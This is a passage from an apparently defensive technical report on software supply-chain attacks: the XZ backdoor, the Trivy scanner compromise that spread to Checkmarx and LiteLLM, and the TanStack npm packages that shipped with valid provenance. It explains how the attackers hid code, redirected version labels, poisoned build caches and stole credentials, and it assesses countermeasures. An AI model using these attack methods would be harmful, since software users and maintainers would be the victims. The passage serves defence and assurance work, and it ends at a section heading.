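On 23 February 2024 Tan added several files to XZ's test data, and two of them contained the back door in disguised form. A compression library needs sample files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them correctly. Reviewers cannot read these files as they would source code. According to a long-standing note in the folder, many of them were handmade and so had no source code to inspect.

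According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, the test files are harmless without trigger code that was never in the repository. Tan put the trigger in the source archive for version 5.6.0, published the next day. Such archives often differ from the repository for good reasons. For example, maintainers add ready-made build scripts so that users need fewer tools. Tan altered one of these scripts and signed the archive. Most distributions built XZ from such archives.

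The signature on Tan's archive was genuine, and reproducible builds from that archive would all have contained the same back door. XZ's source had changed before any distribution started building it, unlike the source at SolarWinds, which changed during the build.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the public disclosure of the attack, Freund (2024) reports that the altered script assembled the back door only on Linux with an ordinary PC processor and particular build tools, and only when the build was producing a Debian package or an RPM package, the format Fedora uses. He thought the last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Inside the login server, the back door replaced a function that checks digital signatures. Anyone with the attackers' secret key could then run commands without logging in, while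 everybody else logged in as usual.

### What the fuzzing change switched off

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests free software by feeding it large amounts of random or altered input to find crashes and memory errors, a method called fuzzing. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, describe two changes that Tan made to XZ's entry there. In March 2023 Tan became the main contact, with Collin's approval. In July Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off a feature called ifunc when it built XZ.

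Ifunc lets a program choose, as it starts, the version of a function that runs fastest on its processor. An account named Hans Jansen had contributed code using ifunc in June, and the back door later relied on ifunc to take control while the login server was starting. Tan justified the request by saying that ifunc did not work with the tool OSS-Fuzz uses to detect memory errors. Lins and colleagues accept that there was a compatibility problem.

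A program on GitHub labelled the request "ready to merge" because Tan was a registered contact with a history of contributions to XZ, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their projects the service tests. This works well for catching honest mistakes, since developers usually know which settings make sense, but a clean fuzzing record covers only what the developers chose to include.

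After the request, OSS-Fuzz continued to test XZ, but without the ifunc code. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) overstate what happened when they write in *Not In My Git Yard* that the attackers "disabled CI fuzzing" (CI, or continuous integration, means automatic checks on each change).

Nobody has shown that the change hid the back door, which Tan added seven months later. In a mailing-list post, *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, Bachmeyer (2024) suspects that Tan made the change to hide it, because the back door's installer did not run when ifunc was off. But the installer would not have run in a fuzzing build made from the repository anyway, because such a build would have lacked the trigger and would not have been producing a Debian or RPM package. The best reason to think the change could have mattered is that the back door caused memory errors elsewhere, so a fuzzing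 build that did contain it might have crashed. Tan may have wanted to guard against that.

In the same month, Tan's account asked for the removal of a compiler warning about some code that used ifunc. An entry in Google's issue tracker suggests, without proof, that this may have been an attempt to hide the back door from people who built XZ with that compiler.

### Why the tests kept passing

A careful assessor could have collected several kinds of test result for XZ 5.6.0:

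| Test | Was the back door present? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| XZ's own tests, built from the repository | No, the trigger was missing | Pass |
| Fuzzing, built from the repository | No, for the same reason | No crash caused by the back door |
| XZ's own tests, built from the archive on a developer's computer | No, unless the build was making a Debian or RPM package | Pass |
| XZ's own tests during a Debian or Fedora package build | Yes | Usually a pass, because compression still worked |
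| A memory checker on the finished Fedora package | Yes | Errors, which testers did see |

In the first three rows, the tests ran on something other than what users would install. In the fourth, they ran on the right software but checked compression, and the back door acted only inside the login server. A clean version and a compromised one would have passed about equally often, as with ordinary tests of Thompson's compiler, so a pass was almost no evidence that the back door was absent.

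Collin noted that the test script automatically tries to decompress every file in the folder, including the malicious ones, although Freund wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The name of one malicious file marked it as corrupt, so XZ should have rejected it, and the script would have counted the rejection as a pass. That result was accurate, but it did not show why the file was there.

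The memory checker, Valgrind, did produce useful evidence. In early March, testers at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, saw errors at the point where the back door took control. These errors were a defeater for the claim that the new version was sound, but Tan dealt with them. Cox describes how Tan published a misleading fix on 8 March and made the real one the next day by replacing the two malicious files, supposedly so that others could recreate them more easily. An assessor counting resolved doubts would have included this one, although the person who resolved it had caused the problem. Someone other than Tan should have confirmed the cause before closing the report.

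Tan also sabotaged a test that ran during the build. XZ can use Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. One of XZ's build systems checks whether Landlock is available by compiling a few lines of code. In late February Tan added a stray full stop to those lines, so they could never compile. The build then treated Landlock as unavailable and left it out without reporting an error.

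### Half a second at login

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a development version of Debian took a lot of processor time, and also saw Valgrind errors. When he tried to log in with a nonexistent username, the server took 0.807 seconds to refuse him with the new liblzma and 0.299 seconds with the old one. The back door spent the extra time searching the server's memory for the function it was designed to replace. Freund first suspected that somebody had compromised Debian's package, then traced the problem to XZ's own archive.

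An assurance case for XZ might have claimed that the library restores files exactly and handles damaged input, and both claims could have been true of version 5.6.0. It is very unlikely to have included a claim about login times. Tan could influence XZ's tests and answer reports about its errors, but could not control what Freund chose to measure.

When Freund started the login server by hand instead of through systemd, the delay at first disappeared, because the back door checked its environment before acting. It also checked for some debugging tools. Like the brake software that recognises a test track, it was easier to detect in ordinary use than in a laboratory.

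The discovery was partly luck, since a faster search might have gone unnoticed, and Freund says he is not a security researcher. The attackers also nearly lost their route into the login server. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

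Developers can look for unexpected behaviour more systematically by testing the claim that a new version behaves like the previous one, apart from known changes. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool, Lily, that does this during fuzzing. It records which kinds of request a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce. In ten-minute runs on 13 programs, Lily caught back doors in 90% of trials on single changes and 83% of trials on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of trials on harmless changes and 4.3% of trials on harmless releases.

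These are good results, but XZ was not among the programs tested. Kokkonis and colleagues concede that a back door protected by a cryptographic check, like the one in XZ, may never activate during fuzzing. To detect the XZ back door, the tool would also have needed to run the login server with a liblzma built as a Debian or RPM package.

AI models can compare the compiled files instead. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised the differences between an older liblzma and the one from version 5.6.0, and correctly classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as benign when it used its own summaries, but as malicious when given GPT-5's. This is weak evidence that the models would detect a new back door, because it is a single, famous case that may have been in their training data.

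### Building from the repository

The most direct remedy is to build from the repository rather than the maintainer's archive. Arch Linux switched its XZ package to this method on 28 March 2024, the day Freund privately warned distributions. Building from the repository would have kept this back door out. Tan could have put the trigger there instead, but other developers would then have had a chance to see it.

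Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only ten used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. For nine, the researchers could not establish where the source code came from, and the rest used archives that developers had made or distributed separately. The sample is small, and because it dates from April 2024, it is a better guide to the original problem than to current practice.

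Some distributions have a technical reason for using the archives. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that his own distribution, NixOS, needs XZ early, while it is still building its basic tools. Building XZ from the repository requires a program called Autoconf, which NixOS cannot build without XZ. The archive contains ready-made scripts that let NixOS build XZ without Autoconf.

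Comparing the archive directly with the repository would cause many false alarms, because archives contain legitimate additions. Malka prefers to build XZ from the archive first, build it again from the repository once the other tools are ready, and compare the results. This check is sensible, but it might have missed the attack if run on NixOS. By Freund's account, the back door went only into Debian and RPM packages, so both NixOS builds could have been clean and identical. The check would have had a better chance of catching the back door on Debian or Fedora.

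PostgreSQL has gone further and made its archives reproducible from the repository. Malka expects other projects to adopt this slowly, because each has to do the work itself. Gentoo's build recipe for XZ, *xz utils 9999.ebuild*, as stored in August 2026, regenerates the build scripts only for the development version. For numbered releases, Gentoo still uses the scripts in the archive. It can check Collin's signature, but Tan's archives would have passed the same kind of check while Tan was a trusted maintainer.

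Another approach is to restrict what a build may read. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) presents Foreman, a small program that records which files each stage of a build opens. When Pappas and Gazzillo set a rule that the compiling stage must not read XZ's test files, Foreman flagged only the two malicious ones. But they chose that rule knowing how the attack worked, and it would have raised dozens of false alarms if they had also applied it to the earlier configuration stage. Foreman is a research prototype, and its users must write the rules by hand.

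### A second reviewer

Lins and colleagues also suggest requiring a second person to approve each change. XZ had two maintainers by 2023, but the second was Tan. Collin read much of Tan's work closely and corrected details as minor as spacing. He also discussed the malicious test files without knowing what they were. He writes that his remark about one technical setting gave Tan "a good excuse" to update part of the back door.

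A rule covering only the repository would also have missed the altered archive, as would a signed statement that somebody had reviewed the source. Collin had checked an archive against his own copy at least once, before the release of version 5.4.5, when he noticed that some file permissions were wrong, rebuilt the archive on his own computer, and found no other differences. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have revealed the altered script, although he would still have had to recognise it as malicious.

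Checking contributors' identities might deter some attackers. Debian's package maintainers meet in person to confirm one another's identities, and Lins and colleagues suggest that other projects could use official digital identity schemes. Participants at a July 2025 meeting on government software supply chains said they wanted to know who had developed their software (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). But criminals can steal an identity or bribe its owner, and developers of privacy tools may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

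XZ now has more protection. Przymus and Durieux report that a long-standing contributor to XZ and Gentoo has become its second main maintainer. A configuration file by James and Collin starts a fuzzing run for every update to the main version of the code, using three error detectors. The fuzzing should catch more accidental faults, but it builds from the repository and looks mainly for crashes and similar errors, so it would probably miss an attack like Tan's. Przymus and Durieux list stricter vetting and shared control of important projects among emerging practices, but do not measure how many projects have adopted them.

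### Support for maintainers

Collin needed help, which made it easier for Tan to gain his trust. Lins and colleagues argue that adequately funded maintainers would have more time for reviews and less need to hand sensitive tasks to people they barely know. These maintainers would also be more expensive to bribe. Funding might not have stopped Tan, who offered free and competent work for two years, but it might have made the complaints about slow progress less effective.

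Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with the XZ project after the attack, only five of whom had been active during the attack's final stage. They found the project more active than before Tan arrived, though many of the 322 may have come only because of the news.

Financial support seems to have changed less. In January 2025 Collin opened an account for voluntary donations, but he cannot accept them from people in Finland because of the country's fundraising law. Donations may help, but they do not guarantee him an income or pay anyone else to check his releases. He was still fixing bugs in March 2026, according to Tukaani's change log.

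## Trivy: a security scanner that carried the attack

The tests on XZ gave genuine results but did not cover the part that was compromised. In March 2026 attackers altered a testing tool itself, Aqua Security's free security scanner Trivy, and used it to steal passwords and keys from the build pipelines that ran it. Within five days malicious versions of other companies' software had appeared, apparently published with stolen keys.

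### What a clean scan is evidence of

A vulnerability scanner lists the components in a piece of software and checks each one's version against a database of published flaws. Trivy does this for source code and for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Developers usually run the scan automatically in the build pipeline, and many set the pipeline to stop if the scanner finds a serious flaw.

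A clean report supports the claim that a release contains no component with a known serious vulnerability. It suits an assurance case because it takes little effort to produce, carries a date and is easy for someone else to repeat. But it covers only known vulnerabilities, so a scan of XZ 5.6.0 in early March 2024 would not have revealed the back door, which had not yet been reported.

Scanners make good targets for attackers. They run in many pipelines, they have to read whatever they check, and people seldom look closely at a report with no findings. Scanners also often run in the same environment where the pipeline keeps the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) it uses to publish software.

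### How the attackers got back in

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated GitHub workflows and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Trivy's team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. Aqua's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), explains that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as the team issued them.

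The attackers returned on 19 March and altered Trivy in two ways:

- They redirected version labels. Many pipelines run Trivy through trivy-action, a wrapper program on GitHub, and choose a version by a label such as 0.34.0. A label only points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough control over the repository can point it elsewhere. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 labels to malicious code, along with all seven labels of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner.
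- They published a malicious release of Trivy itself, version 0.69.4. They changed the release instructions so that the build fetched malicious source files from a lookalike website and skipped a validation step. Trivy's main source code never contained the malicious files, so a reviewer would have found nothing there, as at SolarWinds.

Secondary reports differ on the number of labels. The advisory and the timeline in Aqua's blog post both give 76 of 77, but a technical passage in the same post gives 75, which may explain the difference.

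For each redirected label, the attackers took the newest trivy-action code, replaced one file, and copied the author, dates and description of the original change, so the label looked old. But the forged changes lacked GitHub's signature, and a change dated 2021 could follow one dated March 2026. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each altered label, perhaps because the attackers had used that feature to lock their changes in place.

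On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub, a site that distributes container images. The malicious code in trivy-action searched the pipeline's memory and more than 50 file locations for credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that misspelled Aqua's name. If the transfer failed, the code tried to upload the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

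### Checkmarx

Checkmarx (2026), which sells security scanning tools, says in a summary updated in June that attackers entered its GitHub repositories on 19 March because of the Trivy attack. On 23 March the attackers published malicious versions of two scanning tools for GitHub pipelines and two extensions for code editors. An earlier notice from Checkmarx (2026) names one numbered version of the tool ast-github-action, but Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the attackers compromised all 91 of its labels.

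Checkmarx also failed to shut the attackers out at first. On 22 April they used cached credentials to publish another set of malicious tools, including an image of KICS, a scanner that checks configuration files. The image was online for only 28 minutes, but the SANS Internet Storm Center reports that an automatic update pulled it into the build pipeline of the password manager Bitwarden, and that a compromised Bitwarden release followed the same evening. On 9 May the attackers used access left over from March to publish an altered Checkmarx plugin.

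In its notice of 2 April, Checkmarx said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed data it held. It later found that attackers had copied data from its repositories on 30 March. An assessor should give little weight to a supplier's "no evidence" statement while the investigation is still running.

### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects programs to more than 100 AI models through one interface. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how Trivy probably exposed the package. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, ran every step in a shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing keys there. The altered scanner could therefore read the keys.

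On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. The company FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch writes that the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. The company concluded that the attackers probably controlled that account.

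LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's time fits the downloads better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. Over 40 minutes, downloads of the malicious versions alone would have averaged nearly 3,000 a minute. Over 152 minutes, they would have averaged about 780, or 46% of the normal rate, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations took the newest version.

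Nobody has published a firm count of the victims. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

### LiteLLM again in October

The second attack on LiteLLM had a different starting point but involved the same mistake of leaving an exposed credential valid. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, a first-hand account by a LiteLLM engineer, describes what happened:

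1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but never did.
2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.
3. The attacker tried to make the release system take its code from a malicious repository, but could not get approval. The owner's token made it possible to switch off the restriction.
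4. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Staff had relaxed this rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

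Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen cloud credentials.

The two attacks would have looked different to a customer who checked how LiteLLM published each version. In March the attackers bypassed the official pipeline, and a check for a signed record from that pipeline could have exposed them. After March LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials, which come with such records. In October the malicious version came out of the official pipeline with two approvals, so the same check would have been much less useful. (After the Trivy attack in March, attackers also did this to TanStack, a set of packages for building web applications.)

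### Did the altered scanner still report correctly?

The compromised scanner apparently still worked. The altered trivy-action ran the theft code first and then the genuine scanning code, so users saw the output they expected. The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 started the real scanner and the theft code in parallel. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) describes similar behavior in the April version of KICS, which also sent the scan output to the attackers.

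This conclusion comes from reading the malicious code. Neither Aqua nor Docker describes running the clean and altered scanners on the same software and comparing the reports. But a thief would want the output to look normal, because missing or strange results might prompt somebody to investigate.

A scanner that steals credentials damages an assurance case differently from one that hides findings. If Trivy only stole credentials, a clean report was about as strong as before, but whoever held the credentials might have been able to replace the software after the scan. If it had hidden findings, as Bloomfield and colleagues warned in 2013 that a malicious tool might, the report would have been worthless. The attackers could have tried this because they controlled the file that ran the scan.

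### Which filed results to rerun

Aqua's advisory gives the periods in which the malicious versions were available:

| Component | Available (UTC) | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40 | Users of any label except 0.35.0 |
| setup-trivy | 19 March 17:43 to 21:44 | Users who had not fixed a safe hash |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March 18:22 to 21:42 | Users of that version or "latest" |
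| Docker Hub images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March 15:43 to 23 March 01:40 | Users of those versions or "latest" |

An organisation should rerun any scan that used one of these, including scans after the end times if a local cache might have kept a malicious copy. The original findings were probably right, but a rerun takes little effort. Scans with Trivy 0.69.3 or earlier do not need repeating because of the attack, unless they used an altered trivy-action or setup-trivy.

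The rerun needs the same software and, ideally, the vulnerability database from the original date. A newer database will list flaws that nobody knew about in March, so a longer list of findings would not show that the old report was false.

Results from other tools may need more attention than the scans. Until the organisation replaced a pipeline's stolen credentials, anyone who had them might have been able to alter the pipeline's releases, test logs or stored reports. The organisation should therefore check everything those credentials could have changed since the theft. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a similar check of older releases, in which LiteLLM compared the contents of 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images with the source repository, and reports that all of them matched.

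Attackers could also use the stolen KICS output to find weaknesses that remained. Any decision in an assurance case to accept a minor weakness because outsiders were unlikely to find it would have to be reconsidered.

To learn whether they were exposed, organisations have to search their pipeline logs for the affected tools, the dates and connections to the attackers' websites. Checkmarx warns that scanning application code again will not reveal the theft. The version label in a report does not identify the code that ran, because the same label pointed to different code on different days. The log has to include the hash of that code, and the organisation has to keep the log for as long as it relies on the report.

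### What the controls achieve and cost

#### Pinning to a hash

Pinning, which means naming the exact code to run by its hash instead of a movable label, protected most of the people who used it. The exceptions had pinned trivy-action to a version from before 9 April 2025, which fetched setup-trivy by label. The pinned action was safe, but it installed a malicious dependency, so a tool's dependencies need to be pinned too.

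Pinning a scanner to a hash delays fixes. If a new version corrects a fault that made the scanner miss some components, users of the old hash will keep filing incomplete reports until somebody reviews and updates the pin. Automating the updates saves work but can bring in a malicious version, as happened at Bitwarden.

As a compromise, PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have been longer than every period in the table, but shorter than the five weeks before Freund exposed the XZ back door. It also delays urgent fixes unless users make an exception for them. It might not have helped with trivy-action, because the malicious versions carried old labels and copied dates.

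#### Running the scanner without secrets

A scanner needs to read the software but rarely needs the keys for publishing it. LiteLLM has since divided its pipeline into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. That separation would have kept its publishing keys away from Trivy.

Dholakia and Jaff give no cost figures, but engineers have to rebuild the pipeline and pass files safely between its parts. LiteLLM paused releases for several days while it made changes. Some scans also need a credential to fetch private software, and that credential should be read-only. Blocking unapproved network connections would help against tools like the altered KICS, because scan output can be sensitive even when no keys are present. Neither a read-only credential nor network blocking would stop a scanner from hiding findings.

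#### Replacing all credentials at once

After a breach, the safest order is to revoke every old credential before issuing new ones, so that the attacker can't use an old one to read the replacements. Releases and automated jobs stop until the new credentials are in place. In October LiteLLM even removed every member except one trusted account from its GitHub organisation.

The organisation also needs a complete list of credentials to revoke. If, for illustration, it has 50 credentials and an independent 2% chance of overlooking each one, the chance of leaving at least one valid is about 64%. Using credentials that expire within minutes shortens the list, but it did not protect LiteLLM in October, when the attacker controlled the pipeline that received them.

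#### Using a second scanner

A second scanner would have added little in March, because the first scanner's findings were apparently correct. A second scanner is more useful when the first hides findings, but much of that benefit disappears if one attacker can alter both scanners, as with the databases in the infusion pump example.

That danger is realistic, because an organisation that used both Trivy and Checkmarx's tools for GitHub could have run malicious versions of both within five days. Attackers reached one through the other. A second scanner also uses computing time, may require a licence fee, and takes staff time to resolve differences in results that tampering didn't cause. If it runs in the same pipeline, it is one more program that attackers could use to steal credentials. It is cheaper and safer to run the second scanner only on releases that the assurance case covers, on a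 separate machine with no credentials and no outside connection.

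## TanStack: malicious packages with valid provenance

In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's web-development packages with valid provenance, the record of where an artefact came from and how it was made. The signatures were genuine and the records named the right repository, so the packages got past checks for a signed build record. The attack was on a larger scale than LiteLLM's malicious release that October, which came out of the official pipeline and so would probably have passed such a check too.

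### How a package gets its provenance

npm is the main public source of JavaScript packages, and GitHub owns it. In July 2025 npm introduced trusted publishing, which lets a project release packages from a build service without storing a password or key there. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the GitHub recommendations for npm maintainers* (2026) explains it as a policy that ties a package to one repository and one workflow, a file of instructions for the build service. Once a maintainer has set this up, a release works as follows:

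1. The build service starts the workflow and gives it access to an identity token, a short-lived signed message that names the repository, the workflow and the branch (the line of development).
2. The publishing software sends the token to Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate for a new signing key. The certificate expires within minutes.
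3. The software prepares a statement naming the source repository, the builder and the hash of the package. The statement follows in-toto, an open format for attestations about the steps in making software.
4. The software signs the statement with the new key and records it in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, where nobody can quietly change or delete an entry.
5. npm checks the workflow's identity against the maintainer's settings and publishes the package with its signed statement.
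6. The user's software checks the signature, compares the hash in the statement with that of the downloaded file, and checks that the repository and builder are the expected ones.

Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived publishing key to steal, unlike the pipeline LiteLLM used in March. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised that every package published this way would come with "cryptographic proof of its source and build environment". But this proof is checked only if users have set up their software to do so, and they also need to know how well the build service protects the steps before that check.

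### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA, the graded specification for protecting builds and recording provenance, describes that protection in levels. SLSA's *Build* defines four:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
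| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Users should not rely on the SLSA level a builder claims for itself. The SLSA specification says that verification software should keep a table of the builders it recognises and the highest level it trusts each to meet. A builder missing from the table counts as L1. In the specification's example, a builder claims L3, but the verifier trusts it only to L2.

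A level also covers one artefact, not its dependencies, so a program built at L3 can include a library with no provenance. According to the specification, anyone who follows the chain far enough will reach such components, for example the compiler's compiler's compiler. Thompson described this problem in 1984.

Version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for source code, known as the Source Track. SLSA (2025) put the last draft out for comment until 24 November 2025, and the final text made no further changes. SLSA's *Source* sets these requirements:

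- Source L1: the project keeps its code in a version control system.
- Source L2: the system preserves the full history and issues signed records of who changed what, and when.
- Source L3: the system continuously enforces the project's own rules, for example that every change must pass the tests.
- Source L4: two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch.

The project decides whom to trust, so L4 would not necessarily have stopped the XZ attack, where Jia Tan was one of two maintainers.

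### Six minutes on 11 May

The attackers combined three weaknesses in TanStack's build pipeline, which SLSA's maintainers describe in a post about the attack.

The first was that TanStack ran outsiders' code with the project's permissions. Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub. One of TanStack's workflows, apparently for measuring the size of the finished code, ran automatically on such proposals with access to the main repository's resources. The attacker submitted a proposal containing malicious code, and the workflow ran it.

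The malicious code then put altered files where the release workflow would look for them, in a shared cache of downloaded files that speeds up later builds. GitHub's build service let the two workflows share this cache, although one handled strangers' code and the other published releases.

Finally, the build steps could reach the identity token. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files, whose code read the token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The attackers didn't need to steal an npm password or key, according to a copy of TanStack's review in traeai's *Postmortem*.

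The release workflow was supposed to publish only after its tests passed. The malicious code broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step and failed, but by then the packages were already on npm.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. According to GitLab's advisory, each package received exactly two, a few minutes apart. An outside researcher noticed within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alarm of its own, according to its review as quoted by devtake. npm's rules prevented TanStack from removing the versions immediately because other packages depended on them, so people could still download the malicious files for hours.

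### The spread to other projects

The malicious packages stole credentials from the computers that installed them and used those credentials to infect more packages. By 12 May, security companies had counted at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on npm and PyPI (NewMaxx, 2026, *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*). The counts differed between companies and were still rising.

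Attackers compromised the npm and PyPI packages of the AI company Mistral AI and the PyPI package of Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking the output of AI models. These packages contain code for working with AI models, not the models themselves, but installing one could have given attackers the credentials for other systems that the developer's computer could reach. The automation company UiPath had 65 affected packages.

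heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* cites the security company Socket, which traces the campaign back to 29 April and suspects a group called TeamPCP. Researchers have also linked that group to the Trivy compromise.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says that the company gave outside investigators from Mandiant access to its logs, and that they found "no evidence of code tampering" in the production repositories it delivers to users. This finding deserves more weight than Checkmarx's early statement that it had no evidence of data theft, because outsiders searched the records, but it still depends on the logs being complete.

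### The dispute over Level 3

SLSA's maintainers say that the malicious TanStack packages carried cryptographically valid attestations, but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2. Several reports had said that the attestations were L3, which would mean the attackers had defeated SLSA's highest build level. L3 does not allow a build to poison another's cache, influence a later build in other ways, or reach the service's signing secrets. The attack did all three, and the maintainers argue that a build service that met L3 would have prevented the cache poisoning that made it possible.

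The maintainers are right about the level, and the specification contained these rules before the attack. *Build* also warns that forging L2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform". Users could have worked out the level because the provenance named GitHub's standard hosted build machine as the builder. Software with an accurate table of builders would have treated the packages as L2.

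Users still could not tell the malicious packages from the genuine ones by their provenance. TanStack's maintainers call the attestations "indistinguishable" from those on legitimate packages. The genuine releases used the same pipeline and had the same level, so the provenance contained no warning for a user who accepted L2. A user who insisted on L3 would have avoided the attack, but would also have had to refuse the genuine releases and every other package that had only npm's built-in provenance.

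Insisting on L3 would be reasonable for a few critical components, but users would then need a way to know that a build service meets L3. The specification lets operators assess themselves or hire an auditor, and only those who assess themselves are expected to publish their evidence. A user may therefore have to rely on a certificate about the service that signed the package's certificate. This is the regress of evidence about evidence again, although one good assessment of a build service can support thousands of packages.

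Some evidence of the weakness in TanStack's pipeline was available before the attack. *TanStack Compromised* (2026), by the security company Lupin & Holmes, says that the company's tool had found the whole route on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, by analysing how the project's workflows shared a cache. The company says it alerted all clients who used the affected packages. It sells the tool, and this is its own account, but the weakness it describes matches the one the attackers used. An assessor could have learned more about the risk by reading TanStack's workflow files than by checking every signature.

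### What provenance proves

Valid provenance gives very different amounts of support to the claims that people tend to base on it:

| Claim about a package | Support from valid L2 provenance | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The file has not changed since somebody signed for it | Strong | None |
| The signature came from a run of the named workflow | Strong | None, if the signing service is sound |
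| No outside code influenced that run | Weak | Isolation between builds, as at L3 |
| The maintainers meant to release this file | Weak | Confirmation from a maintainer |
| The source code is harmless | None | Code review and testing |
| The dependencies are sound | None | Separate evidence for each one |

The malicious TanStack files had not changed since signing, and the signatures came from the real release workflow. SLSA's maintainers accept that the evidence was accurate, although the build was not what TanStack intended. They also say that no policy applied to the attestation can fix this, because the attackers had taken over the process that legitimately produces it.

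Provenance also does not protect against a maintainer who has been tricked or bribed. Nine days before the attack, Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) called the protection an illusion for this reason. The SLSA specification does not cover producers who deliberately publish malicious software.

#### How much a valid record is worth

The value of a valid record depends on how attackers usually work. Suppose that every genuine release of a package has valid provenance. Suppose also that attackers make 90% of malicious releases with stolen npm keys, which leaves them without provenance, and the other 10% by taking over the official pipeline. Valid provenance is then ten times more probable for a genuine release than for a malicious one, so its likelihood ratio is 10. If half of all attacks came through the pipeline, the ratio would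 be 2. If all of them did, it would be 1, and the record would be no evidence at all. (The percentages are illustrative.)

Both kinds of attack occur, but nobody has published the proportions. *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads*, by the security company Endor Labs, counts at least 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages in another campaign, and reports that they typically spread through stolen publishing tokens and without provenance. A user's software could have flagged such a release if the project's earlier releases had provenance, but missing provenance would not have been a warning sign for a project that had never supplied any.

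By contrast, the malicious packages had valid provenance in TanStack and at least two later cases. Red Hat lost control of more than 30 packages in June, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance. As more projects stop keeping long-lived keys, attackers will have more reason to target the pipeline, which would make valid provenance weaker evidence than it is now.

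Provenance would also help against an attack like the one on XZ. The SLSA specification treats making a source archive from a repository as a kind of build, which should have its own provenance. Linux distributions that accepted only archives built by a hosted service would have refused the one that Tan made personally.

### Controls beyond the signature

#### Isolating builds

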